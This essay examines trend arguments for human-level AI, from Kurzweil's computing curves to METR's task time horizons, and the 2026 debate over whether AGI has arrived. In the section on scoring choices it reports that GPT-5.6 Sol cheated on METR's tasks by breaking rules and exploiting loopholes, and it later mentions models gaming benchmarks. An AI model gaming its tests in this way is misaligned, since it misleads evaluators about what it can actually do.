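In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) plotted the computing speed that $1,000 would buy, using 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. That speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote. He estimated the human brain's speed by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second in each connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He projected that $1,000 would buy that much computing in about 2023, and as much as all human brains together in about 2049.

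The estimate for the brain was rough, but Kurzweil argued that being wrong by orders of magnitude would shift the date by only a few years. With one doubling a year, an estimate ten times too low makes the predicted date 3.3 years too early, and one a thousand times too low makes it ten years too early. This tolerance for error is a strength of arguments from exponential growth, but it applies only to errors in the amount of computation. The argument could still fail if a brain's abilities depend on something other than the number of its calculations.

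To support premise 2, continued growth, Kurzweil offered his law of accelerating returns. Evolution and technology both use the products of one stage to make the next, he argued, so both speed up. His model for computing has two quantities, the power of computers (V) and the knowledge of how to build them (W). Power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows in proportion to power, because better computers help engineers to design better ones. It follows that

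dW/dt = kW

and the solution is exponential growth. Kurzweil then added spending that also grows exponentially, which makes the growth rate itself increase.

The result depends on the first assumption. If improvements get harder to find, so that power rises only with the square root of knowledge, computing power grows in a straight line despite the feedback. Kurzweil considered his assumption conservative because innovations tend to multiply one another's effects. The presence of feedback alone doesn't show which assumption is right, so the argument has to rely on the historical data.

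He also answered the objection that growth always flattens. Any one method of computing follows an S-curve, with a slow start, a rapid rise and a levelling off. He expected Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to end by 2019 and a new method to take over. This had already happened four times, as electromechanical calculators gave way to relays, then vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits.

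Four successful transitions from one technology to the next are evidence for a fifth, but they don't guarantee it. A similar graph of passenger travel speeds drawn in 1965 could have shown trains replacing horses, propeller planes replacing trains, and jets replacing propeller planes. Apart from Concorde, which stopped flying in 2003, airliners have hardly become faster since.

After hearing Kurzweil speak in a San Francisco bookshop, Damien Sullivan, posting to an email list as phoenix (1999), raised two doubts of this kind. First, Kurzweil was talking about computers in 2050, which at one doubling a year meant about fifty more doublings, or a 10¹⁵-fold increase for the same money. Second, Sullivan wondered why nobody had asked about the cost of chip factories, which was also rising exponentially. In Kurzweil's model, growing expenditure speeds up progress. The factory costs Sullivan pointed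 to suggest that progress may also require growing expenditure, in which case the trend lasts only as long as investors can keep paying.

Kurzweil repeated the argument in Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), where he considered the complaint that such predictions extrapolate without justification. He replied that an evolutionary process needs only its own growing order and the chaos of its environment, and that both are "essentially without limit". This reply is too abstract to answer a question about the price of factories. He expected $1,000 of computing to equal all human brains by 2055, adding, "of course, I may be off by a year or two". Seven years earlier he had said 2049, so the aside makes the forecast sound more precise than its history warranted.

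### Whether hardware was the main thesis

Searle and Kurzweil's disagreement over whether the book was mainly about hardware bears on premise 3. If hardware is necessary but not sufficient, as Kurzweil insisted, human-level AI is unlikely before hardware reaches the human level, but we can't infer from that date how much later the software will come. A sceptic can therefore accept every figure on Kurzweil's graph and still doubt that human-level AI is near.

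So Kurzweil needed a second forecast for the software. His plan to copy the brain's design relied on scanners whose resolution was also improving exponentially. He cited the Human Genome Project as a precedent, since it would have taken thousands of years at its early rate of progress but finished on time. This second trend argument has a weaker premise 3 than the first. The genome project was complete once researchers had read the sequence, but engineers who can see every connection in a brain still have to work out what the connections do. Kurzweil drew this distinction for the genome in remarks printed in *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), where he said that researchers had most of its raw data but had not fully reverse-engineered it.

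In the same remarks, he said that when the book came out, people had doubted that computers would ever have the capacity of a brain. Three years later, he thought that far fewer people doubted this, and that the remaining doubt was about software.

Searle was unimpressed by Kurzweil's appeal to reverse engineering. He replied in The New York Review of Books that the book contained "virtually nothing" about how the brain works and concentrated on the advantages of better hardware. Searle was right that a forecast of software needs evidence about software, though Kurzweil had correctly identified what his conclusion required.

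They also argued about the chess computer Deep Blue. According to Searle's review in The New York Review of Books, it examined 200 million positions per second, while a good player might consider a few hundred in all. More computing did produce better chess, so premise 3 was roughly true for that one game. But even there, IBM's programmers had to design a formula with about 8,000 factors to evaluate positions.

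### METR's time horizon

The best-known trend line of the 2020s measures what machines can do rather than how fast they calculate. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the time that people with the relevant skills typically need for tasks the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR found that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

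To measure a horizon, METR's researchers first pay skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and record how long they take. For tasks that nobody has completed under timed conditions, the researchers estimate the length. The model then tries each task several times. Finally, the researchers fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success, p, to the human time, t:

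p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

β measures how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon, the value of t at which the formula gives one half.

METR corrects several misreadings of the measure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A two-hour horizon refers to the time people need for a task, not the time the model spends on it, and models are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one.

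The time horizon is a better basis for a trend argument than computing power because the tasks themselves require some intelligence, so nobody has to assume that calculations produce it. Measuring tasks by how long they take people also makes the locus of quantity more persuasive. Everyone knows that a month's project usually demands more of a person than an hour's chore, so a rising line looks like a worker advancing to harder jobs. Whether the line tracks intelligence in general depends on how well these tasks represent all the others.

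### From half a day to a working month

METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. A working month is about 167 hours, so the number of doublings between them is

log₂(167/12) ≈ 3.8

The date then depends on how long a doubling takes. In January 2026 METR (2026) estimated the doubling time at 196.5 days over the whole period since 2019, 130.8 days since 2023 and 88.6 days since 2024. If the trend holds, models would reach month-long tasks in early 2028 at the slowest of these rates (about 747 days after Opus 4.6), in the middle of 2027 at the second (about 497 days) and in January 2027 at the fastest (about 337 days).

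The starting point is uncertain too. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) notes that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving little evidence of its upper limit. In March, METR (2026) also calculated the model's horizon without the publicly available tasks and got 7 hours 11 minutes. The table repeats the calculation for each of these starting points.

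| Starting horizon of Opus 4.6 | Doublings to 167 hours | Days at 88.6 per doubling | Days at 130.8 | Days at 196.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours (bottom of the interval) | 5.1 | 448 | 662 | 995 |
| 7 hours 11 minutes (private tasks only) | 4.5 | 402 | 594 | 892 |
| 12 hours (main estimate) | 3.8 | 337 | 497 | 747 |
| 66 hours (top of the interval) | 1.3 | 119 | 175 | 263 |

Halving the starting horizon lengthens the forecast wait by one doubling time, while halving the growth rate doubles the wait, so the first thing to check in such a forecast is how the speaker chose the rate. The fastest of METR's three rates covers the shortest period, and part of its speed came from a change of test. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55 per cent and that of one version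 of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent, although neither model had changed.

The 12-hour figure and the January doubling times also come from slightly different methods. On 3 March METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent and changed those of earlier models less. The 12-hour figure includes the correction, but the doubling times don't and would be somewhat longer if METR recalculated them.

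One of the measure's main authors, writing for METR (2026), trusted the long-run trend more than any single model's score. The original paper projected that this trend would reach a working month in 2030. The table gives earlier dates, even at the slowest rate, because Opus 4.6 scored above the old trend line.

Nobody had tested a model on a task of that length when METR made these estimates. The suite contained no task longer than 30 hours, and METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that took eight hours or more. In October, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for them. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though each step multiplies the horizon by ten. Some of the past growth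 was easier than it looks on the graph, which weakens the case for premise 1, steady growth. The scale was more regular above 30 minutes.

In November 2026 METR replaced its task suite. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe the capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in the full title of their update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The new suite includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A forecast made now should start from the new measurements rather than February's 12-hour figure.

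### How scoring choices change the headline

A trend line needs one number for each model, and that number can depend on decisions that readers never see. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested in the same set-up. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR normally counts an attempt as a failure when the model breaks the rules or exploits a loophole. Under that rule, Sol's time horizon was about 11.3 hours. Counting the same attempts as successes raised it to over 270 hours, well beyond a working month. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval that R&D World reports as 13 to 11,400 hours.

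The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours comes entirely from the choice of scoring rule. It is about 4.6 doublings, or some 600 days of progress at 130.8 days per doubling. METR's usual rule seems the most sensible of the three, since someone who asked for working software did not get it. But it may underrate the model, which might have completed some of those tasks without cheating. METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement, so neither "no better than February's model" nor "past the one-month mark" is a fair headline.

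A model's score also depends on its harness, the software that feeds it information and carries out its actions. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out the rules of unfamiliar, game-like environments, all of which people can solve. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day. The model scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 per cent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing which information stays available to the model.

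Both figures are genuine. The one from the standard harness is fairer for comparing models, and the other better shows what Astra can do when well equipped. A trend line has to use the same setup throughout. Claude Opus 5 scored about 30 per cent in July, and joining that point to 99.9 per cent counts a change of equipment as a gain in intelligence. Even the like-for-like rise was steep, since the best model in March had scored about half of one per cent. Whether any score on this test amounts to AGI depends on how AGI is defined.

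### Will the curve flatten?

The oldest reply to a trend argument is that growth curves flatten, which attacks premise 2. Most growth does flatten in the long run, but it is hard to predict when, because the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential. METR gives this as a reason for not fitting an S-curve to its data. It had seen no sign of slowing, and without one, tiny differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. There may still be a ceiling, even though the data can't locate it.

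In a talk reported by R&D World, Gary Marcus argued that the scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the data and computing used to train it, are "empirical observations, like Moore's Law", and that "Moore's Law ran out". He said scaling had begun to fade, citing Meta's Llama 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, which he found "just okay".

The comparison with Moore's law is a weaker objection than it seems, at least against Kurzweil, who had predicted that Moore's law would end and another method would take over. Any sceptic who expected progress on METR's tasks to stop with GPT-5 was wrong. In METR's January table, GPT-5 had a horizon of 214 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5, released three months later, had 320 minutes. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its suite could not reliably measure horizons above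 16 hours. It is less clear how much progress sped up, and Lee thinks the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be a statistical artefact.

Marcus may still be right about the method he criticised. Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics came from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for answers that a computer can check. That looks like Kurzweil's pattern of one method taking over as another slows down. Progress might next plateau on tasks where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, because reinforcement learning is harder to use there. For its November update METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Judgement may be improving more slowly than other skills, or it may be improving at the same rate from a lower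 starting point, and repeated measurements of the same tasks are needed to distinguish these explanations.

### The first-step fallacy

Some sceptics accept that the curve will keep rising but deny that it leads to human-level AI. Hubert Dreyfus compared claims of progress in AI to a tree climber's claim of progress towards the moon. In "A History of First Step Fallacies" (2012), he credited the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel with naming this mistake the first-step fallacy. The fallacy is to treat an early success as a first step towards a goal when nobody has shown that more steps of the same kind will reach it.

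The image is an objection to premise 3. The climber can measure his height accurately, but no amount of climbing produces a rocket. This is a good reply to anyone who argues from improvement alone. It is weaker as an argument that human-level AI is far off, because first steps that do lead to the goal look the same at the time. The Wright brothers' gliders could not take off under their own power, but they were still a step towards aeroplanes.

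A sceptic who compares AI progress to climbing a tree to reach the moon needs to say what ability corresponds to the rocket for the comparison to work as an argument. Dreyfus did this when he pointed to the ways people cope with ambiguity and pick out what matters. Others can then check whether machines are getting better at those things too. Handling unfamiliar environments is a reasonable test, and ARC-AGI-3 scores show rapid improvement in one kind of unfamiliar environment. The sceptic may answer that little games are just another tree. But someone who says this after every success, without naming a task that would count as progress toward human-level AI, is no longer making a claim about machines.

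### Benchmarks, jobs and reliability

A more detailed objection to premise 3 is that benchmark tasks differ from jobs, and METR agrees. Its tasks are self-contained, come with clear instructions and can be scored automatically, whereas most jobs involve other people and unclear goals. METR compares the person in its measurements to a new hire or a freelancer who has never seen the project. It found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole than when it was scored automatically.

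Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, concludes that the measure is almost no evidence of whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. He also complains that the group of people METR timed was too small and unrepresentative. That complaint matters less for the trend. If those people were all slower than typical experts by the same factor, every model's horizon would be too long by that factor and the doubling time would not change. The trend would be wrong if the error grew with task length, which is possible because METR estimated the lengths of most of the long tasks.

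His first complaint raises the question of whether real work lags behind benchmarks by a fixed distance or is falling further behind. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight, but similar exponential growth in other kinds of task. A factor of 40 to 100 is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, which means a delay of about two years at 130.8 days per doubling, or roughly three to three and a half years at 196.5 days. If jobs follow this pattern, the benchmark is an early indicator of what will happen to them.

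Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their own work to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks there than the charts suggest. It also finds that between June and October, the length of tasks AI could complete at OpenAI with 80 per cent success grew far more slowly than an extrapolation of METR's chart implies. This is the right kind of evidence because it concerns the rate of progress as well as the level. But it covers only a few months at one company, and Lee says that a few months of METR's data were too noisy to establish an acceleration.

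The objection that a 50 per cent success rate is not reliable concerns premise 4, the human level. An employee who failed at half of his assignments would not keep the job, so matching people means succeeding far more often. For Opus 4.6, the horizon at 80 per cent success was only a little over an hour. People would delegate some work only at success rates of 98 per cent or more, and METR can't yet measure horizons at that level. One of its researchers estimates that measuring a 99 per cent horizon would take about 300 varied tasks of every length, more than the January suite contained.

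METR replies that the 50 and 80 per cent horizons have grown at similar rates, and it expects horizons at higher success rates to do the same. If it is right, unreliability would also mean a delay. The 50 per cent figure averages over tasks with very different success rates. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. Users could rely on it for the first group only if they knew which tasks those were, and otherwise would have to check everything.

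The time horizon is weakest as evidence about human-level AI at premise 4, because its scale includes no marker for human level, whereas Kurzweil's had a rough one. A month is just a round number. METR's researcher points out that it isn't clear what a three-year horizon would mean, since people on three-year projects talk to colleagues and get feedback from managers, and METR's tasks included no such exchanges.

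He thinks one argument for a human level is good. A machine that could do whatever people can do would succeed at tasks of any length, so its horizon would be infinite. A horizon that doubles at regular intervals never becomes infinite, so growth would have to become faster than exponential at some point. The AI Futures Project builds this acceleration into its forecasts, using a number for how much easier or harder each doubling is than the one before. According to METR's researcher, there is little data to set that number, and changing it can move the forecast date of the first fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

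## Deciding what counts as human-level intelligence

Forecasting human-level AI requires choosing what to compare a machine with and which similarities matter, because no list of tasks or trend line can determine when a machine has reached the human level. Mitchell (2024) pointed out in *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence* that large companies and governments were making important decisions based on what they thought AGI would entail, while researchers still disputed whether the term had a coherent meaning.

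### Essences, model cases and prized words

The locus of essence is the argument that the best member of a class is the one that most fully represents it. Dog show judges use it when they rank the most typical spaniel highest, but they must first agree on what makes a dog a spaniel. Likewise, a good reference program ranks above a toddler if intelligence is essentially giving right answers, but not if it is essentially learning.

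An argument from a paradigm case starts from a clear example instead of a definition, but it still needs a reason for choosing one example over another. Suppose a park admits bicycles but bans mopeds, and someone arrives on an electric bicycle. It has pedals like a bicycle and a motor like a moped, so the warden can't decide by comparison alone and has to ask what the rule is for. If the park banned mopeds for their noise, a quiet electric bicycle can come in, but if the worry was speed, perhaps it can't.

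In 1938 the American philosopher Charles Stevenson described a third technique, which he called persuasive definition. The speaker changes what a word covers but keeps the approval or disapproval that people attach to it. For example, a café might start calling its soup "homemade" because the staff heat it on the premises. Customers still like the word, though it no longer refers to what they liked.

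People can redefine a term honestly, as astronomers did in 2006 when they announced a new definition of "planet" and explained why Pluto no longer qualified. A redefinition misleads when the audience keeps drawing conclusions that are valid only under the old meaning.

Arguments about AGI often combine the three techniques. A speaker picks a model case, treats one of its features as the essence of intelligence, and then applies the prized word "intelligent" to any machine that has it.

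### How the model case shapes the verdict

The New Atlantis' *The Trouble with the Turing Test* notes that Turing based his forecast on sustained question-and-answer conversation rather than on a feat such as grandmaster chess or proving theorems. Conversation can turn to almost any subject, so it tests breadth. Others have chosen different tasks. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* quotes the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, who predicted in 1970 that machines would soon "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight". It also describes the "coffee test", often credited to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine has to enter a stranger's home and make coffee.

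| Model case | Feature treated as essential | How a current chatbot compares |
|---|---|---|
| Chess champion | Beating strong opponents | Specialised chess programs are better suited to this |
| Conversation partner | Talking sensibly about anything | Very well, at least in typed conversation |
| Child | Learning from few examples | Badly, since it needs far more text than a child ever hears |
| Employee | Getting better at a job over months | Badly, if it can't keep learning on the job |
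| Visitor making coffee | Coping with an unfamiliar kitchen | It can give instructions but has no hands |

According to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2026 compared current AI to a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". His comparison judges AI as an employee. Someone who judged the same system by its conversation could reasonably call it human-level.

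Which test is useful depends on what the comparison is for. The coffee test, which asks a machine to enter an unfamiliar home and make coffee, is a poor test of intelligence in general, because the physicist Stephen Hawking would have failed it for most of his life. But a care home that wants to know whether a machine could look after its residents would learn more from the coffee test than from an exam.

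### Deep Blue

Chess was the most famous model case of the twentieth century. In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. The simplest argument from that result is:

1. Playing chess like a world champion takes great intelligence.
2. Deep Blue played chess like a world champion.
3. Therefore Deep Blue had great intelligence.

The first premise generalises from people. A person who plays superb chess can also hold a conversation, find the way home and learn a new card game, so skill at chess seems like good evidence of a capable mind. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. Deep Blue showed he was wrong, because it could only play chess.

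Searle, in his 1999 review of Kurzweil's book in The New York Review of Books, argued that Kasparov's match against Deep Blue had no significance for psychology. He said that Kasparov was planning, remembering earlier matches and "quite literally, playing chess", while none of this happened inside the machine. Searle thought the real contest was between Kasparov and a team of engineers, and he compared the result to a pocket calculator beating a mathematician at arithmetic.

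In a letter in The New York Review of Books, Kurzweil denied that he had cited Deep Blue as evidence of superior intelligence. He said he had used it to contrast the machine's approach with human chess, which relies on recognising subtle patterns. Searle replied by quoting the next page of the book, where Kurzweil had written that one could say Deep Blue was "indeed thinking through the implications of each move" and that it was Kasparov who had little time to think. The quotation weakens Kurzweil's denial, though he could consistently believe that the machine thinks but does so differently from a person.

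Kurzweil thought the essential feature of a chess champion was working out the consequences of a move, while Searle thought it was being aware of the game. For a forecast of human-level AI, though, the important fact was that Deep Blue could do little besides play chess. Kurzweil himself said it did not play the way humans do, so its victory was weak evidence that machines would soon match people at recognising patterns.

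Searle also saw no reason why people should then dismiss chess as unimportant, as Kurzweil had predicted they would. He wrote that chess, like football, is built around human abilities and limits, and that football would not suffer if engineers built a steel robot that nobody could tackle. Searle was right about chess as a game, since people still play it and follow the champions. But chess did lose its standing as a test of machine intelligence, which is close to what Kurzweil had predicted.

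Some commentators looked for the human difference in feeling instead. The Los Angeles Times published *If a Machine Can Win at Chess, What Good Are We?* after Kasparov drew a match with another computer in 2003. The article recalled him shouting "Machine cannot beat me!" and observed that Deep Blue had caused a torment it could never feel. That is true and may be important, but hardly anyone before 1997 had proposed suffering over a defeat as a test of intelligence.

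### The AI effect

AI researchers have long complained that once a machine can do something, people stop counting it as intelligence, a pattern they call the AI effect. A well-known version of this complaint, attributed to the computer scientist Larry Tesler, is that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet.

The complaint has some force against anyone who drops a test only because a machine has passed it, but there can be a good reason to drop one. A teacher who treats neatness as a sign of careful work should stop once pupils hand in printed essays, because a printer makes neatness easy. Similarly, skill at chess was a good sign of general ability as long as only people played well, but Deep Blue showed that a fast search and a good scoring formula were enough to play well.

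Sceptics who give up a test after a machine passes it should be able to say what the test was meant to show and why the machine's way of passing doesn't show it. Searle could do this for chess because he could describe how Deep Blue chose its moves. This is much harder for a language model, since even its developers can't describe how it reaches most of its answers. Calling the process "statistical" doesn't explain which abilities the model lacks.

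Neither the AI effect nor the complaint about it is evidence of when human-level AI will arrive. If people stop counting each task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it, no machine will ever count as human-level, whatever it can do. A proponent who shows that people have unfairly dismissed ten achievements has shown only that those ten should count, and a hundred more may remain.

### The 2026 dispute in *Nature*

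In February 2026 two philosophers, a linguist and a computer scientist argued that the human level was already behind us. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, answered their own question with "the evidence is clear". Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can do.
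2. We judge whether other people have general intelligence by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and we should judge machines the same way.
3. The best language models have given as much evidence of general intelligence as we ask of people, or more.
4. The things these models lack, such as a body and goals of their own, are not essential to intelligence.
5. Therefore some machines already have general intelligence.

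Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on a site for philosophers, quotes writers who rely openly on paradigm cases. They consider any exact threshold arbitrary, but say that people clearly have general intelligence and a pocket calculator clearly does not. They also call the conclusion "straightforward" by "reasonable standards", once one clears away confusions and avoids bias. That wording makes critics of the standards look unreasonable before they have given their reasons.

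In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, the philosopher Edward Feser (2026) attacks the premise that defines human-level intelligence by performance on cognitive tasks. He argues that the definition is circular, because "cognitive" tasks are just tasks that take intelligence. He also finds it too broad, because it fails to separate intelligence from mimicry. He compares it to defining gold as a yellow metal, which wouldn't let a miner prove that he has found gold, since pyrite is yellow too. Finally, he says the definition misses the essence of intelligence, which he takes to be the capacity to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another. In his view, skill at mathematics and language follows from intelligence in the way that being clear and liquid follows from the chemistry of water.

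The circularity objection is the weakest, because one can list cognitive tasks, such as translating a letter or checking a proof, without first defining intelligence. The gold example is stronger, but it doesn't show that performance is irrelevant. Miners can tell pyrite from gold by how it behaves, since pyrite is brittle and much lighter. If mimicry differs from intelligence in a similar way, a harder test should reveal the difference.

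Feser believes that no test of performance could settle whether a computer is intelligent. He compares computers to stage magicians, who only simulate magic, however good the show, because their methods are ordinary. He argues that computers only simulate intelligence because they respond to the physical form of symbols and not to their meaning. This argument is close to Searle's Chinese Room and has a similar difficulty. We know that sleight of hand isn't magic, but we don't know how brains produce understanding, and neurons also respond to physical signals. Feser can answer that human thought isn't wholly physical, but many readers will not accept that.

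One of his readers asked whether he thought there was any specific behaviour computers would never manage. Without an answer, his argument implies nothing about what machines will do or when.

**Judging by behaviour.** In the comments on Daily Nous, Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, objected to the second premise. He wrote that shoppers can usually tell at a glance whether something in a grocery is real fruit, but that a glance would no longer be enough if they learned that many people were making imitation fruit. By the same reasoning, it isn't prejudice to take into account that a person's good answers come from a human brain, while a machine's come from something engineers built to produce such answers.

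In their reply, *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*, Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus similarly argue that matching human performance on a task does not establish general intelligence. They note that trained pigeons can tell whether a photograph contains people, even if they have never seen it before, but nobody concludes from this that pigeons reason flexibly. They also cite a study in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. Their ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgment while the models tended to answer confidently.

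This is good evidence of a difference between people and those models, but confidence is also behaviour. The researchers found the difference by observing more of the models' behaviour, not by discovering how they worked inside. So the study supports improving behavioural tests more than abandoning them.

In a summary for the University of California, Johnson describes three levels of evidence behind the third premise. The lowest is adequate conversation. The next includes gold-medal results at olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several fields, and the highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and his colleagues claimed that models had reached the lower two levels and argued that AGI doesn't require the highest, which few people reach.

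Marcus and his co-authors reply that benchmarks are easy to game, because developers train models on material that resembles the tests. They mention medical models that stayed accurate even when researchers removed key information from the questions, which suggests the models had learned to exploit the test. This is a serious objection to treating high scores on familiar exams as evidence of human-level intelligence.

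Their economic evidence is weaker. They cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years, but that is another forecast, so it can't show what machines can do now. Even if it is right, a small rise wouldn't prove that machines lack ability, because businesses can be slow to use capable machines, as they can be with capable people. They also cite 2023 studies of how much of people's work AI could do, but those concern much older systems.

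Seven months after the *Nature* article, critics had a harder result to explain. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra needed fewer actions than the typical person on 96 per cent of the levels in unfamiliar games whose rules it had to discover. This is evidence against a general claim that AI can't adapt to anything new, but it doesn't show that AI adapts reliably outside such games, which have fixed rules and definite goals.

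The argument relies heavily on its fourth premise, which depends on the locus of essence, an appeal to what is essential to intelligence. Chen and his colleagues say that a model that acts only when asked is like the Oracle of Delphi, and that people would credit an alien with intelligence even if they knew it only by radio. They answer the objection that models learn slowly by saying that a chess master who took ten years to reach a level is as good at chess as someone who reached it in one.

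That is true if intelligence is the set of skills one has, but if it is the ability to acquire skills, the faster learner is more intelligent. ARC Prize defines AGI in the second way, as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, "as efficiently as a human can". In a comment on Daily Nous, Daniel Story also found something "shifty" in how the *Nature* article treats the body. The article defines AGI by what people can do, yet calls it human-centred bias to expect a machine to do what people do with their bodies. The authors could reply that their definition says "almost all", but they would then need to say how much "almost" excludes.

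Other critics locate the essence of human intelligence elsewhere. In *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026) object that comparing AI with an individual's intelligence "misses something essential" about human intelligence. Such phrases have little force unless the writer names what is missing and explains why a machine without it would fall short.

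Chen and his colleagues make a reasonable case that language models are broadly competent, and a weaker one that they can do almost everything a human mind can. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) points out that Chen and his colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The change matters because many people associate AGI with machines that could take over most office jobs, and the article's evidence does not show that language models could do this.

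### Who said that AGI had arrived

The *Nature* article stated a standard, but Jensen Huang has declared that AGI has been achieved using someone else's standard or none. In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him how long it would be before an AI could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars, a test that Fortune (2026) called "very unusual". Huang replied, "I think it's now." He then added, "You said a billion, and you didn't say forever," according to *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise* (Jacobs, 2026).

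Huang had in mind an AI agent that might create a briefly popular app. He said many people use such things for a couple of months before they fade. But Fridman's question is interesting because it involves a founder, someone who hires people, deals with rivals and keeps a business going. Huang kept the billion-dollar criterion but left out most of what makes a founder a good model case. In the same interview, he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at "zero percent".

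In September, Huang declared for the second time that AGI had arrived (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). As the AGI Society complained, he named no test that time, whereas in March he had at least used Fridman's test.

On a podcast in July 2026, Sam Altman used a different prized term when he said, "We are now, like, in the singularity." In *AI singularity explained*, Shivam traces the idea to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 described a machine that designs a better machine, which then designs an even better one, faster than people can follow. The writer Vernor Vinge later used "singularity" for the point beyond which the future becomes unpredictable. On this older account, AGI normally comes before the singularity.

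Altman had been more careful in his June 2025 essay, "The Gentle Singularity", where he described a "larval version" of self-improvement and said it was not the same as an AI autonomously updating its own code. He had also predicted that year that AI would surpass human intelligence across the board by 2030, according to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Singularity*. So either progress had been far faster than he expected, or by July "singularity" meant something milder than it had for Good. If the meaning was milder, listeners had no reason to infer that machines were now improving themselves without people.

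Marcus complained in The Week that none of the executives announcing the singularity had defined it. Bostrom suggested that people might pass the singularity without noticing, just as someone falling into a large black hole could cross the point of no return without seeing anything change. But if nobody can tell at the time, Altman would also have no way of knowing that it had happened.

### A test for the goalposts charge

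Each camp accuses the other of moving the goalposts, that is, changing the standard to avoid losing. Chen and his colleagues say that critics treat having a body as a requirement for intelligence only when they are judging a machine. Marcus and his co-authors appeal to older definitions of AGI, especially a 2007 one by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, and say that proponents have weakened the definition.

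That definition doesn't help the critics as much as they suggest. Legg and Hutter measure the intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum covers every computable environment μ in which the agent can earn rewards. V is the total reward the agent can expect there, and K is the length of the shortest program that produces the environment, so simpler environments count for more. The formula rewards generality, as the critics say, but it considers only what the agent achieves and not how it works, an approach the critics object to elsewhere in the same reply. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because there is no general method for finding K. Legg and Hutter also didn't specify what score counts as human-level, so they set no threshold that a proponent could have moved.

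Accusing someone of moving the goalposts is fairer if that person stated the original standard, did so before the result was known, and meant it for the same purpose as the new one. A critic who never thought chess measured intelligence didn't move the goalposts by dismissing Deep Blue's win over Garry Kasparov in 1997, even if other critics did.

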